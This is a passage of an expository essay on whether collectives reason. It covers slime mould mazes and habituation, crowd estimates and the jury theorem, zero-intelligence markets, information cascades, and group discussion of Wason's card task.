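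Reid and colleagues also compare a slime mould's network filling a maze to a map that a robot builds before planning its route. The slime mould destroys this map by using it. When it has finished, its body no longer holds any information about the other passages, though the slime it left there might.

The best evidence for reuse comes from the Hanoi maze. After a slime mould had connected the food, Reid and Beekman changed the maze. The slime mould often withdrew completely and then flowed through again, keeping some parts of its old network and rebuilding others. This time it always found a route of the shortest possible length. Its aversion to old slime may have steered it away from the longer routes. If so, it used stored information to solve a changed problem, which is part of what the model test requires, though the goal was still to connect the same kind of food.

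Physarum also seems to store information about time. In 2008, Saigusa and colleagues exposed slime moulds to short spells of cold, dry air at regular intervals, such as once an hour, and the moulds slowed down each time. After three spells, they slowed down when a fourth was due, even though none came. They returned to a steady pace when the spells stopped, but a single spell six hours later brought the anticipatory slowing back. Physarum may keep time with the rhythms that drive its contractions, but this explanation was still untested in 2023.

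### Whether a slime mould learns

Habituation, one of the simplest forms of learning, is a decline in the response to a repeated stimulus that turns out not to matter. In *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016) tested for it by making slime moulds cross a short agar bridge to reach food every day. The bridge contained quinine for 140 of them, caffeine for 70, and neither for another 200. Both substances are bitter and Physarum avoids them, but the concentrations were too low to harm it.

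On the first day, slime moulds took about an hour to cross a bridge of plain agar and about four hours to cross one with quinine, over which they extended only a very narrow part of the body. Caffeine delayed them for almost five hours before they moved onto the bridge. By the sixth day, those that had become used to quinine were crossing twice as fast and spreading out almost as widely as the slime moulds on plain agar.

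The slime moulds might merely have become tired or generally less sensitive. To rule this out, the researchers gave caffeine to some of the quinine group and quinine to some of the caffeine group on the sixth day. These slime moulds behaved as if they had never encountered a repellent. After two days on plain bridges, the quinine group avoided quinine as strongly as on the first day, while the caffeine group had only partly recovered its response. The response declined with repetition only for the familiar substance and came back after a rest, which is what biologists look for in habituation.

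It is less clear what changes inside the cell. In *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds*, Boussard, Delescluse and colleagues (2019) looked for a physical basis of this memory, using salt as the repellent. According to CNRS's *Slime mould absorbs substances to memorise them*, habituated slime moulds contained ten times as much salt as others after six days. In a neutral environment, they got rid of the salt within two days and lost their habituation along with it. The researchers also injected salt into slime moulds that had never been exposed to it, and two hours later these behaved as if habituated.

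This elegant result weakens the case that the slime mould learned. A wet sponge takes up less water than a dry one because it has already absorbed some, but nobody would say that it has learned. Quanta Magazine (2018) makes the general point that organisms can adapt to changes without learning. However, *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* defines learning in single cells as a change of internal state caused by a stimulus, followed by an appropriate change in how the cell responds to that stimulus. Absorbed salt fits that definition. Every memory must consist of some physical change, so finding the change does not by itself show that there was no memory.

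Smith-Ferguson, Burnham and Beekman (2021) also report a conflicting result for salt. In *Experience shapes future foraging decisions in a brainless organism*, they repeatedly exposed slime moulds to light, salt or lavender on the way to better food, and those exposed to salt became more likely to avoid it. They suggest that their slime moulds may have accumulated more salt than those in the earlier experiments. If so, salt inside the cell would reduce avoidance at low levels and increase it at higher levels. For quinine, *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* describes the mechanism as not yet adequately explored.

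Dussutour's team also found that a slime mould that had never been exposed to a repellent ignored it after fusing with a habituated one. Fusion leaves a single cell containing the mixed fluid of both, so this result is expected if that fluid contains the absorbed repellent. Quanta describes the result as acquiring a learned behaviour directly, which makes it sound like teaching.

The more ambitious claim that slime moulds can learn by association has less support. In associative learning, an animal comes to treat one stimulus as a sign of another, as Pavlov's dogs did when a sound came to signal food. In 2011, Shirakawa and colleagues paired food with low temperature, which Physarum normally avoids, and afterwards slime moulds moved towards the cold. The slime moulds may simply have become used to the cold, and temperature also affects how fast they move and how well they sense chemicals.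 The researchers have conceded that simpler explanations are possible. By 2023, no other published study had claimed associative learning in Physarum.

None of this comes close to passing the transfer test. The switch between quinine and caffeine was good evidence of habituation because experience with one had no effect on the other. A slime mould that had learned something more general, such as "bitter bridges are harmless", should have crossed the second substance more readily. The mazes don't provide evidence of transfer either, because experimenters have used them to study how Physarum finds its way and have not run the same individual repeatedly to see whether it learns anything it could use elsewhere.

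### The experimenter's part in the solution

*On Having No Head* presents Physarum as an organism that computes and makes decisions without neurons. There is a good case for this. Its parts influence one another until one option prevails, and Reid and colleagues compare this with models of decisions in the brain. If that process counts as deciding in a brain, it seems arbitrary to withhold the word because the parts are stretches of a single cell. (Whether such broad uses of "cognition" are helpful is a separate dispute.)

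A sceptic can reply that much of the cleverness belongs to the experimenter. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* describes Physarum as behaving "as if" it had intelligence in an artificial "diorama" built in a laboratory. On a bare plate with two pieces of food, a plasmodium gathers over both and keeps a thick tube between them, because it has to feed and remain connected. In a maze, the same process traces the shortest path. The experimenter chose that path as the goal and arranged the walls and food so that the plasmodium's growth would reveal it.

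In 2007, Nakagaki and colleagues placed two pieces of food so that the slime mould's tube between them had to cross from a dark area into a brightly lit one. The tube bent at the border and kept more of its length in the dark, much as a ray of light bends when it enters glass. Light takes the quickest route, but nobody thinks it works out which route that is. *On Having No Head* treats this kind of minimisation in Physarum as a starting point for understanding goal-directed activity. But it could equally be a reason to think a system can reach an optimum without having a goal.

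But experimenters also supply the problem when a rat runs through a maze or an ape chooses between two cups. The objection must therefore be that "shortest" describes the result but plays no part in producing it. For the maze, this is probably right. Suppose one passage is half as long as another, but so narrow that a tube inside it can be only half as wide. The narrow tube would have a sixteenth of the wider tube's conductivity and would carry an eighth as much fluid. On Tero and colleagues' equations with µ at 2, a plasmodium that began with a tube filling each passage would lose the shorter tube, because the longer one needs four times the conductivity to outlast it and would have sixteen times.

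The objection is weaker for the U-shaped trap, where growing towards the sugar leads the slime mould into the barrier, and it usually gets out only if it can detect where it has already been. The objection is also weaker for the bandit experiment, where the first few blocks often pointed to the wrong arm. In both experiments the slime mould does store and combine information, but this doesn't require anything that works as a premise, because each trace or past find affects growth directly.

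The self-check test shows this most clearly. A person who believed that the left passage was the best route, and also that the right one was, would have to give up one of those beliefs. A plasmodium can keep a tube in each passage without making a mistake, and whether one of them later disappears depends on flow and on µ.

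## Human crowds and markets that produce accurate estimates

Unlike an ant or a piece of slime mould, a person can often reason about the problem their group solves. This makes it easy to assume that a crowd reasoned its way to a good answer, even when its members did all their thinking separately and only a sum or a set of trading rules combined their answers.

### Guessing the weight of an ox

Visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards, threw out 13 that were defective or illegible, and ranked the other 787. In *Vox Populi* (1907), he reported that the median, or middle guess, was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. He preferred the median on democratic grounds, since a majority of the guessers would reject any other figure as too high or too low.

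Both numbers were slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, found from the worksheets that the median was 1,208 and the true weight 1,197. The mean guess matched the true weight exactly, though about half of the individual guesses were below 1,162 or above 1,236.

Galton thought the average competitor was about as well qualified to judge an ox as the average voter is to judge most political issues. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, suspected that the great majority of competitors were butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle. He was extrapolating from similar contests in Cornwall, but if he was right, the result is little evidence about crowds of people who know nothing about the subject.

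### Why the errors cancel

A simple identity governs every average of this kind:

(average guess − truth)² = average of (guess − truth)² − variance of the guesses

The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean, so it measures how much people disagree. Suppose three people guess the weight of a 100-kilogram pig as 80, 110 and 125. Their errors are 20, 10 and 25, and the average squared error is 375. The mean guess is 105, and the variance around it is 350. Subtracting 350 from 375 leaves 25, which is the square of the crowd's error of 5.

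The identity holds for any numbers, including readings from faulty scales. Because a variance is never negative, the crowd's squared error cannot exceed the average squared error of its members. The crowd can still do worse than its best member. If the true value is 100 and the guesses are 110, 115 and 120, everyone errs in the same direction, and the mean is off by 15 while the best guess is off by 10.

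In *Making the Difference*, Page uses this kind of mathematics to argue that diverse ways of predicting reduce a group's error. That is true if the members' own accuracy stays the same, but disagreement helps only when it comes from errors that offset one another. If the person who guessed 80 had guessed 40, the variance would have risen to about 1,372 and the crowd's error from 5 to more than 8.

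### Majorities that are nearly always right

Larger groups can also be more accurate when they vote between two options instead of averaging estimates. The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. If one option is correct, each voter has the same probability, greater than one half, of choosing it, and the voters judge independently, then the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the number of voters increases (keeping it odd to avoid ties).

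With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of p³ + 3p²(1 − p). If each voter is right 60% of the time, this is 0.216 + 0.432, or about 65%. The same calculation gives 75% for 11 voters and 98% for 101.

Independence means that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. Fundação BIAL's *understanding the world collectively* gives three reasons why people are not independent: they receive similar information, share a history and culture, and have similar minds. If 101 voters all take their answer from one newspaper that is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time, and adding more voters who rely on that newspaper does not improve its accuracy.

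The other assumption, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, matters just as much. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time with three voters, 25% with 11 and 2% with 101. Voters can be this inaccurate when a problem is hard and wrong answers look convincing.

*The more the merrier?* (Amir, Amir and colleagues, 2018) compared two puzzles that about 17 or 18% of people could solve. In one, people had to find a closed loop through a diagram that visited every point once. Anyone can check such a loop by tracing it. The other was a game in which two players take turns moving to an unused point, and the first who cannot move loses. Checking a proposed winning move requires finding an answer to every reply the opponent might make.

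The researchers then showed people correct and incorrect solutions. The correct solution was accepted by 88% of those who had failed to solve the loop puzzle, but by only 36% of those who had failed to solve the game. Even if everyone who solved the game recognised the winning move, only about 47% of a large group would accept it, so the majority would probably reject it.

A bigger group still has one advantage, which is that it is more likely to contain someone who has found the answer. At a success rate of 17%, that is true of about 43% of groups of three and 89% of groups of 12. Amir and colleagues combined the two effects in simulations based on the rates they had measured. For the game, performance peaked at 12 members and then declined. No real groups voted, and nobody discussed the solutions, which might have changed the result. (Small groups that argue about a problem are a separate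 case.)

### Prices as pooled information

A market can use information scattered among many people without anyone collecting guesses or counting votes. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices coordinate buyers and sellers who each know only their own needs and costs. In his example, a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and users of tin economise, though hardly any of them know why it has become scarce.

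Economists measure a market's success by its efficiency, the gains from trade it achieves as a share of the largest gains possible. Suppose three buyers value one unit of a good at £10, £8 and £3, and three sellers can each supply one unit at costs of £2, £5 and £9. Their total gain is largest, at £11, when the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers. Any price between £5 and £8 leads to these trades, because it is too high for the third buyer and too low for the third seller. If the £3 buyer instead gets the £2 unit and the £10 buyer gets the £5 one, the gain is only £6 and efficiency is 55%. A planner would need all six numbers to find the right price, and no one in a market knows them all.

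Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested how clever traders have to be by replacing people with programs that made random bids and offers. Each market had 12 traders and ran as a double auction, in which buyers and sellers can name prices at any time and a trade takes place when a bid meets an offer. Sellers picked a random price between their cost and an upper limit of 200, and buyers picked a random price up to what the unit was worth to them. The programs had no memory and did not learn.

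Ladley (2012) reports in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* that these markets reached about 99% efficiency, as did markets of business students. Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that the pair spent months looking for a mistake in their software and found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

This is partly because the auction selects among the traders, giving the trade to the highest bid and the lowest offer. In the example above, a £10 buyer who bids at random between nothing and £10 outbids the £3 buyer 85% of the time. The bids therefore carry information about what the good is worth to each buyer, although the programs have no strategy for conveying it.

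Another part comes from a rule in Gode and Sunder's auction. Every trade cancelled all the other bids and offers, so traders who had named an unsuitable price could name a new one. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, simulated 200 random traders with and without this rule. Average efficiency was 91% with it and 50% without.

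The programs also had to avoid trading at a loss. When Gode and Sunder removed this restriction, efficiency fell to about 90% and prices did not settle. They called the restriction a budget constraint and treated it as a rule imposed by the market. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that a market can stop buyers from spending money they do not have, but cannot stop a person with £50 from paying £20 for something worth £10 to them. Refusing to overpay is the trader's own choice and a minimal kind of rationality.

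Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that prices converged in the random markets. The standard deviation of prices within a trading period was typically 8.53 with random traders and 1.70 with people. The random traders' prices tended to draw closer together during a period, then scattered again at the start of the next. *Zero is Not Enough* reports that traders with a simple form of learning came significantly closer to human results.

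The critics seem to be right that the no-loss rule is a form of individual rationality. Sunder himself now describes it as a weak form, though one almost indistinguishable from a budget limit. It is still surprising that, with suitable rules, a market can allocate goods well among traders who do little more than avoid losses. A steady price, however, seems to require traders who learn.

### When people copy one another

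Condorcet's voters do not see one another's votes. In 1992, economists published models of information cascades, which can occur when people see earlier choices. Suppose people take turns choosing between two restaurants. Each person has a private tip that is right 60% of the time, and can see earlier choices but not the tips behind them.

The first person follows their own tip. If the second person's tip points the other way, the evidence is balanced, and we can assume that they follow their own tip too. If the first two people both choose restaurant A, the third should choose A even if their own tip favours the other restaurant, because two tips outweigh one. Nobody can then infer the third person's tip from their choice, so the fourth person is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that. If the first two people choose differently, their tips cancel out, and the third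 person is in the same position as the first.

The first pair to agree is wrong with probability 0.4² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or about 31%. A long queue therefore ends up at the worse restaurant about 31% of the time, whereas a majority vote on 101 private tips would pick it only about 2% of the time. Everyone in the queue reasons correctly from what they can see, but the group does badly because most of its information never reaches anyone else. Similarly, an ant colony can stay on a long branch because early ants went that way.

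In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested a milder kind of influence on 144 students in Zurich. The students sat in groups of 12 and answered six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. They estimated each answer five times and earned money for accuracy but not for agreeing. Between estimates they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates or, in the control condition, nothing about the others.

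The ordinary mean was inaccurate even before any copying. There were 198 murders, but the mean of the first estimates was 838 because a few were enormous. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates and converts the result back, was 174. Across the six questions, the ordinary mean was closer to the truth than individual first estimates only 21.3% of the time. On a logarithmic scale, the mean was closer 77.1% of the time, so the researchers used the geometric mean to judge the crowd.

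When students saw others' estimates, their own estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the crowd's estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. The researchers scored its position from 6, when it lay between the two middle estimates, to 0, when it lay outside the range, and social influence lowered the score by about one point.

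Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, replied that individual estimates had improved. The error identity explains how both sides can be right. Suppose the three people guessing the pig's weight each move halfway towards their mean of 105, to 92.5, 107.5 and 115. Their average squared error falls from 375 to 112.5, but the mean is still 5 too high. If they move nine tenths of the way, their guesses become 102.5, 105.5 and 107. Each guess is now closer to the true weight of 100 than before, but all three are too high, so an outsider who assumed that the truth lay somewhere among them would be wrong.

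In *Reply to Farrell*, Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) accept that individuals improved and argue that the danger lies in that outsider's mistake. This is a narrower claim than saying that copying makes crowds wrong. In the Zurich experiment, copying mainly removed the advantage of asking many people instead of one, whereas a cascade can make the group's choice worse.

Social influence can even make a group's estimates more accurate. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. Groups did better with unequal influence among members when the first estimates included a long tail of extreme values, and with more equal influence otherwise. An equal average counts every extreme guess as much as any other, while a person who happens to have more influence is unlikely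 to have made one of the few extreme guesses.

### Where the reasoning takes place

On most accounts, a butcher who judges an ox's weight from its breed and build is reasoning. It is less clear that averaging the guesses is reasoning. A statistician who averages them because they are independent evidence about the weight is reasoning too, but someone who has no idea what the numbers mean would get the same result. Similarly, the random traders do not reason, so if their market does, its rules for matching bids with offers must by themselves amount to reasoning.

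Both the average and the price pass the pooling test, since each depends on information that no single member has. But in Plymouth, Galton did the pooling, and without his calculation there would have been 787 guesses and no group estimate. A market combines its members' information through their trades, and the members respond to the resulting price, which makes a market more like an ant trail than like the Plymouth guesses.

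A price does better than a trail on the model test in one respect, because people can use it for purposes nobody had in mind when it formed. A manufacturer can use the price of tin to decide whether to design a new kind of can. But the manufacturer supplies the goal. The price also does not preserve the separate costs and needs that produced it, so nobody could work out from the price alone what would happen if a particular mine reopened. Ismael counts free markets as self-organising systems for roughly this reason.

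Averaging works for guesses about both oxen and murders only because the arithmetic does not depend on what the numbers are about, so its generality is not evidence of transfer. When the ordinary mean failed in Zurich, Lorenz and colleagues, not the crowd, recognised that people had trouble with the order of magnitude and switched to logarithms.

Pooling guesses also doesn't ensure that the resulting estimates are consistent. Suppose that three people guess the weights of the front and back halves of an ox as 500 and 500, 600 and 700, and 700 and 600. If each person adds their two guesses, the totals are 1,000, 1,300 and 1,300. The median guess for each half is 600, which implies a total of 1,200, but the median total is 1,300. Galton's method has no step that would detect this contradiction, and majority votes on connected questions can go wrong in a similar way.

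Markets have something that resembles a self-check. If wheat costs £5 in one town and £7 in the next, merchants can buy in the first and sell in the second until the prices converge. Random traders may not close such a gap, since Ladley reports that efficiency drops when they can trade in several linked markets. It seems that merchants have to notice the gap to close it, and they close it for profit, whether or not anyone regards the two prices as inconsistent.

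## Human groups that argue through a problem

In a discussion, people give reasons as well as answers, and the others can examine those reasons before accepting them. People guessing at the Plymouth livestock show did not have to explain their guesses. Talking helped people only slightly when they had to move a T-shaped load through a maze, but it can help much more with a logic problem. Psychologists have studied this mainly with the card selection task that Peter Wason introduced in 1966.

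### The four cards

An experimenter shows someone four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are A, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must the person turn over to test the rule "All cards with a vowel on one side have an even number on the other"?

Most people choose A and 4, the two cards that the rule seems to mention. They are right about A, because an odd number on its back would break the rule. The 4 cannot break it, because the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant on the back of an even number. The K cannot break it either. But a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule, so the correct answer is A and 7.

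The usual explanation of the mistake is confirmation bias, a tendency to look for evidence that fits a claim rather than evidence against it. There are 16 possible selections, including turning over nothing, so someone who picked at random would be right about 6% of the time.

### Groups that solve it

Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, gave the task to 143 undergraduates. Of the 32 who worked alone, 9% chose the right cards. The rest discussed it in 20 groups of five or six. Half of the groups began with the discussion, and 70% of these were right. In the other half, members first answered alone, and 80% of these groups were right. Some groups succeeded even though no member had chosen A and 7 at first. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* cites two other comparisons with smaller gains, from 9% to 50% and from 20% to 63%.

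A majority vote would not have produced these results. If each person has a 9% chance of being right, a majority of five will be right less than 1% of the time. The groups probably didn't just adopt the answer of a member who already had it either, because at that rate only about 40% of the groups would have had such a member. This calculation is rough because the 9% represents three people out of 32. If the true rate were 20%, about 70% of the groups would have had a member with the right answer.

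Better evidence comes from *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021), a collection of 500 online discussions. Participants chose their cards alone, discussed the task by text for about five to seven minutes, and chose again. The share of correct answers rose from 11% to 33%. Of the groups that reached a correct answer, 43.8% had no member who had started with it. *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024) takes this as a sign that discussion does more than spread the best initial answer. Extra time to think probably explains only part of the gain, since in pilot studies for a different logic problem, only about 5% of participants changed their answer while writing down their reasons.

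A discussion doesn't always end in agreement, or in agreement on the right answer. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used 100 of the same human groups as a benchmark for simulated ones. All the members agreed on the right cards in 11% of the human groups and on wrong ones in 13%. About a fifth of the participants never wrote a message, which lowers both figures because a silent member's original answer still counted. About half of the 45 groups in which everyone wrote something reached full agreement.

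### An answer that nobody brought

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have all chosen A and 4. Ben asks what they would learn from turning over the 4. Ana realises that neither a vowel nor a consonant on its back would break the rule. Chloe then asks which cards could break it, tries the 7 and sees that a vowel on its back would. The others check this and agree. None of them had the answer at the start, but each had to take only a small step, which the others could easily check.

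Finding the right cards is much harder than recognising a good argument for them. The loop puzzle that Amir and colleagues used was similar, in that most people who had failed to find a solution could recognise one. One person with a good argument can therefore persuade a majority that is wrong, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins".

Marmosets, small South American monkeys, also solve problems better in groups, but without exchanging reasons. Sehner, Willems and colleagues (2022), in *Problem-solving in groups of common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)*, tested 25 captive marmosets on four food puzzles, both alone and in their own groups. The researchers compared each real group with a pooled group, made by combining the results of animals tested alone, to control for the fact that a larger group is more likely to contain a clever individual.

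The real groups did better. In the hardest puzzle, a marmoset had to remove a stick, pull a slider and then pull up a string with food on the end. Eight animals in real groups solved it a total of 51 times, while only two solved it alone, once each. The marmosets that solved a puzzle needed about as many attempts in a group as alone. But those that had not yet solved it kept trying longer in a group, and they tried harder in the 30 seconds after another animal first succeeded.

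The experiment could not rule out that the marmosets also imitated one another. Either way, they could see that a puzzle had a solution and perhaps how another animal reached it. A person who only sees someone choose the 7 is in a similar position. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the counterintuitive answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers.

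### Good arguments or confident people

Someone who understands a problem may also sound more certain, so the others might be following that person's confidence instead of judging the argument. Trouche, Sander and Mercier tried to separate these two explanations in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*.

They first gave 42 students in Paris three short puzzles. One asked how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but many people say 10. After answering each puzzle, the students read an argument that another participant had given, with no sign of how confident that person was. Students who were wrong and read an argument for the right answer adopted it in 18 of 40 cases. In the 35 cases where students were right and read an argument for the wrong answer, nobody switched.

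The next experiment used a harder problem. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The correct answer is yes, because there are only two possibilities. Either Linda is unmarried and the married Paul is looking at her, or she is married and has her eyes on the unmarried Patrick. Most people say there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

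Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 39% changed their minds after reading a single argument for the right one, and nearly all of them could then justify the right answer. Those who had been more confident were no less likely to change. In a control experiment, the researchers changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person, which makes the argument invalid. Only one of 26 people who had correctly said there was no way to tell changed their answer, so people were evidently responding to the logic and not just to how clever the argument sounded.

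The researchers then had students in Switzerland solve the original problem alone and then in groups of three to five. In the 22 groups they analysed, 22% of the students were right alone and 63% after discussion. All eleven groups with at least one member who had been right alone ended with the right answer. In five of them, one person persuaded others who all shared the same wrong answer. In four of the eleven, the most confident member had not been right alone, so following that person would have misled the group. Three other groups found the right answer although every member had started out wrong.

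Eleven groups is a small sample, and the researchers left out one group that had rejected a member's correct answer. Its members had argued that some people, such as widowers, might be neither "married" nor "not married". But the result fits the experiments with printed arguments, which had many more participants and in which a confident tone of voice could not sway anyone.

### Did reasoning evolve for argument?

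If people reason badly alone and well together, reasoning seems poorly designed for solitary use. Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason*, suggest that this is because its function is to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate the arguments others produce. On this view, confirmation bias is useful to a speaker, who needs reasons for a position and can leave listeners to find the reasons against it. Mercier argues that people are better at evaluating arguments than at producing them, so reasoning works best when people really disagree.

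Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning*, objects that Mercier and Sperber's theory depends on it being an evolutionary advantage to get other people to believe what you already believe, and that they have not adequately defended this claim. The advantage isn't obvious, because if I know where the best fruit is, convincing you of it may only leave less for me.

Mercier and Sperber had already stressed, in a 2011 reply to other critics, that reasoning is for evaluating arguments as well as for convincing people, and they concluded that it also helps people acquire knowledge. The listener clearly benefits, since a person who can recognise a good argument will learn more from others and be harder to mislead. This explains less about how the speaker benefits. Persuasion would benefit the speaker when people have to act together, as when a hunter needs companions to take a particular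 route, but such situations would have to be common enough to shape how reasoning evolved.

The experiments show real gains from discussion, but they don't settle whether reasoning evolved for argument. People could be good at evaluating arguments because it did, or because an ability that evolved for solitary planning also works on what other people say.

### When talking does not help

For a group to reach the right answer through discussion, someone who has it must be able to demonstrate it, and the others must know enough to follow. Trouche and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which discussing a physics problem led 13-year-olds to more wrong answers. The problem depended on the difference between ordinary speed and speed of rotation, which the children had probably not learned.

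Even a simple demonstration can fail to persuade people if no one explains why the obvious answer is wrong. Trouche and colleagues gave French ten-year-olds a problem about a collector who buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, but many children said €10, because buying the stamp back for €10 more than it had sold for looks like a loss. Groups in which someone had the right answer adopted it in only eight of 13 cases, compared with 14 of 15 for two other problems, and confidence seemed to matter more. A child could add up the payments correctly but still be unable to explain why buying the stamp back at a higher price was not a loss.

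People also have to treat a question as something they can prove. In *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (2025), Massolo and Traversi had Argentine psychology students judge whether conclusions followed logically from premises, first alone and then in small groups. Accuracy rose from 71% to 78% for arguments about everyday facts and from 67% to 77% for arguments about abortion. "Truth wins" fitted the factual arguments best, but on abortion the groups tended to follow the majority, even though the logic was equally provable. Massolo and Traversi suggest that the students may have argued about abortion itself, but they call this speculative, and 92% of the sample were on the same side of the abortion debate.

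On the factual arguments, no group was right unless at least one member had been right alone, but when only one had been, the group was right just 27% of the time. Most of these failures involved an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, such as "All flowers need water, all roses need water, so all roses are flowers". This finding needs some care because the students only had to say yes or no, so a lone member could be right by luck and have no argument to offer. Trouche and colleagues avoided this problem by counting an answer as correct only if the person could justify it.

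Discussion can fail for a different reason when each member knows something that the others do not. Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates. Candidate B has four strengths, and all three people know about all of them. Candidate A has six, but each person knows about a different two. Each therefore prefers B, although their combined information favours A. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus found that student groups often chose the worse candidate in situations like this. People tend to talk about what everyone already knows, and when they agree from the start, they have little reason to look further.

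Pressure to agree makes this worse. Trouche and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs worked on easy mathematical problems. The more confident person was wrong in 12 pairs, and seven of these pairs adopted the wrong answer. In another experiment, people who were the only ones with the right answer sometimes kept quiet if they were unsure of it. *Reasoning and Argumentation*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, concludes that discussion helps when members share an incentive to find the answer but disagree about something.

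### Many small discussions

If talking improves reasoning but makes people's errors more alike, dividing a crowd into small groups that don't communicate with one another can preserve some of the benefits of both discussion and independence. Navajas and colleagues tried this in 2018 with a live audience of 5,180 people, who answered general knowledge questions such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. People first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer to each.

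The average of the groups' answers was considerably more accurate than that of the individual ones. Combining the answers of four groups, or 20 people, gave a better estimate than averaging thousands of individual guesses. Within each group, someone could compare the tower with a building whose height they knew, and the others could correct an unlikely figure. Because the groups were separate, a bad argument in one could not affect the others.

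Part of the gain may have come from groups dismissing wild guesses, which takes little reasoning. In the last step, a computer averaged the groups' answers, much as Galton averaged the guesses about the ox, and this required no reasoning. The experiment shows that argument within groups and averaging across them can work together, but the crowd as a whole did not reach its answer by arguing.

### Is there a general group ability?

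Some groups may be good at solving problems in general. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists describe with a single factor, general intelligence. Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, reported a similar factor for groups. In their studies, 699 people worked in groups of two to five on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. The factor was only weakly related to the members' average or highest intelligence. It was more closely related to how well they read other people's feelings and how evenly they took turns to speak.

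Credé and Howardson reanalysed the evidence in 2017 and concluded that the case for a single factor was weak, because the factor explained little of the variation in performance on many of the tasks. A few groups that made no effort, and so scored badly on every task, could also be enough to make scores correlate across tasks as if they reflected a general ability.

Riedl and colleagues (2021), a team that included Woolley, then analysed a much larger dataset of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups from 22 studies. They found support for a general factor and reported that how a group worked together predicted it better than members' individual skill did. The original result is therefore less likely to be an accident of a small sample, but a test by researchers not involved in the theory would be more independent.

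Even if a general factor in group performance were well established, it would be little evidence that groups reason. It would show that some groups consistently do better than others across tasks, but not how they do it. A statistician could find a general factor in ant colonies' scores too, if large colonies were better than small ones at foraging, moving nests and carrying loads. Reasoning does not require such a factor either, since a group might solve Wason's task by careful argument and still be very bad at brainstorming.

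### Which steps belong to the exchange

Abstract reasoning certainly takes place in these groups. To see that the 7 matters, someone has to think about what would make a rule false, not just about letters and numbers. The four tests help distinguish what the members do from what the group does.

Discussion groups can pass the pooling test, as Ana, Ben and Chloe did when they combined three partial insights. The groups that succeeded without an initially correct member are evidence that something like this happens in real groups. But the hiring example shows that people may fail to combine what they know even when they could simply tell one another.

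On the model test, the group has a good store of information in what its members have said and remember. Once they agree on what would break a rule, they can use the same idea to test a different rule. After the discussion ends, this knowledge remains only in the members' memories and any written record.

The evidence on transfer also concerns individuals. After the group discussion in Switzerland, the students worked alone on two new problems. In one, three people lived on consecutive floors. The person at the top had a dog and the person at the bottom did not, but students were not told about the person in the middle. They had to decide whether someone without a dog lived directly below someone with one. This problem had the same structure as the one about Paul and Linda. The other looked similar, but the correct answer was that there was no way to tell, so students could not solve both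 by always answering yes. Of the 55 students whose groups had found the right answer, 31 solved both. This is clear evidence of transfer, which the ant and slime mould experiments did not provide, but it shows transfer by individual students. The researchers did not give the groups a second problem to solve together.

A recent study of fake news provides weaker evidence. Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante (2026), in *Thinking together*, had 111 students judge two true and two false news stories on a six-point scale. The students then discussed half of the stories in groups of three and wrote down their own arguments about the others. Accuracy on false stories rose from 3.84 to 4.35 after discussion, while the rise after writing alone was too small to be significant. Accuracy on true stories did not improve. Students who discussed first also became better at judging a false story alone (from 3.72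 to 4.17), which the researchers see as a possible sign of transfer. But the students who wrote first started at 4.04 and stayed at about 4, so the apparent transfer may partly reflect the first group's lower starting point. The researchers call their evidence preliminary.

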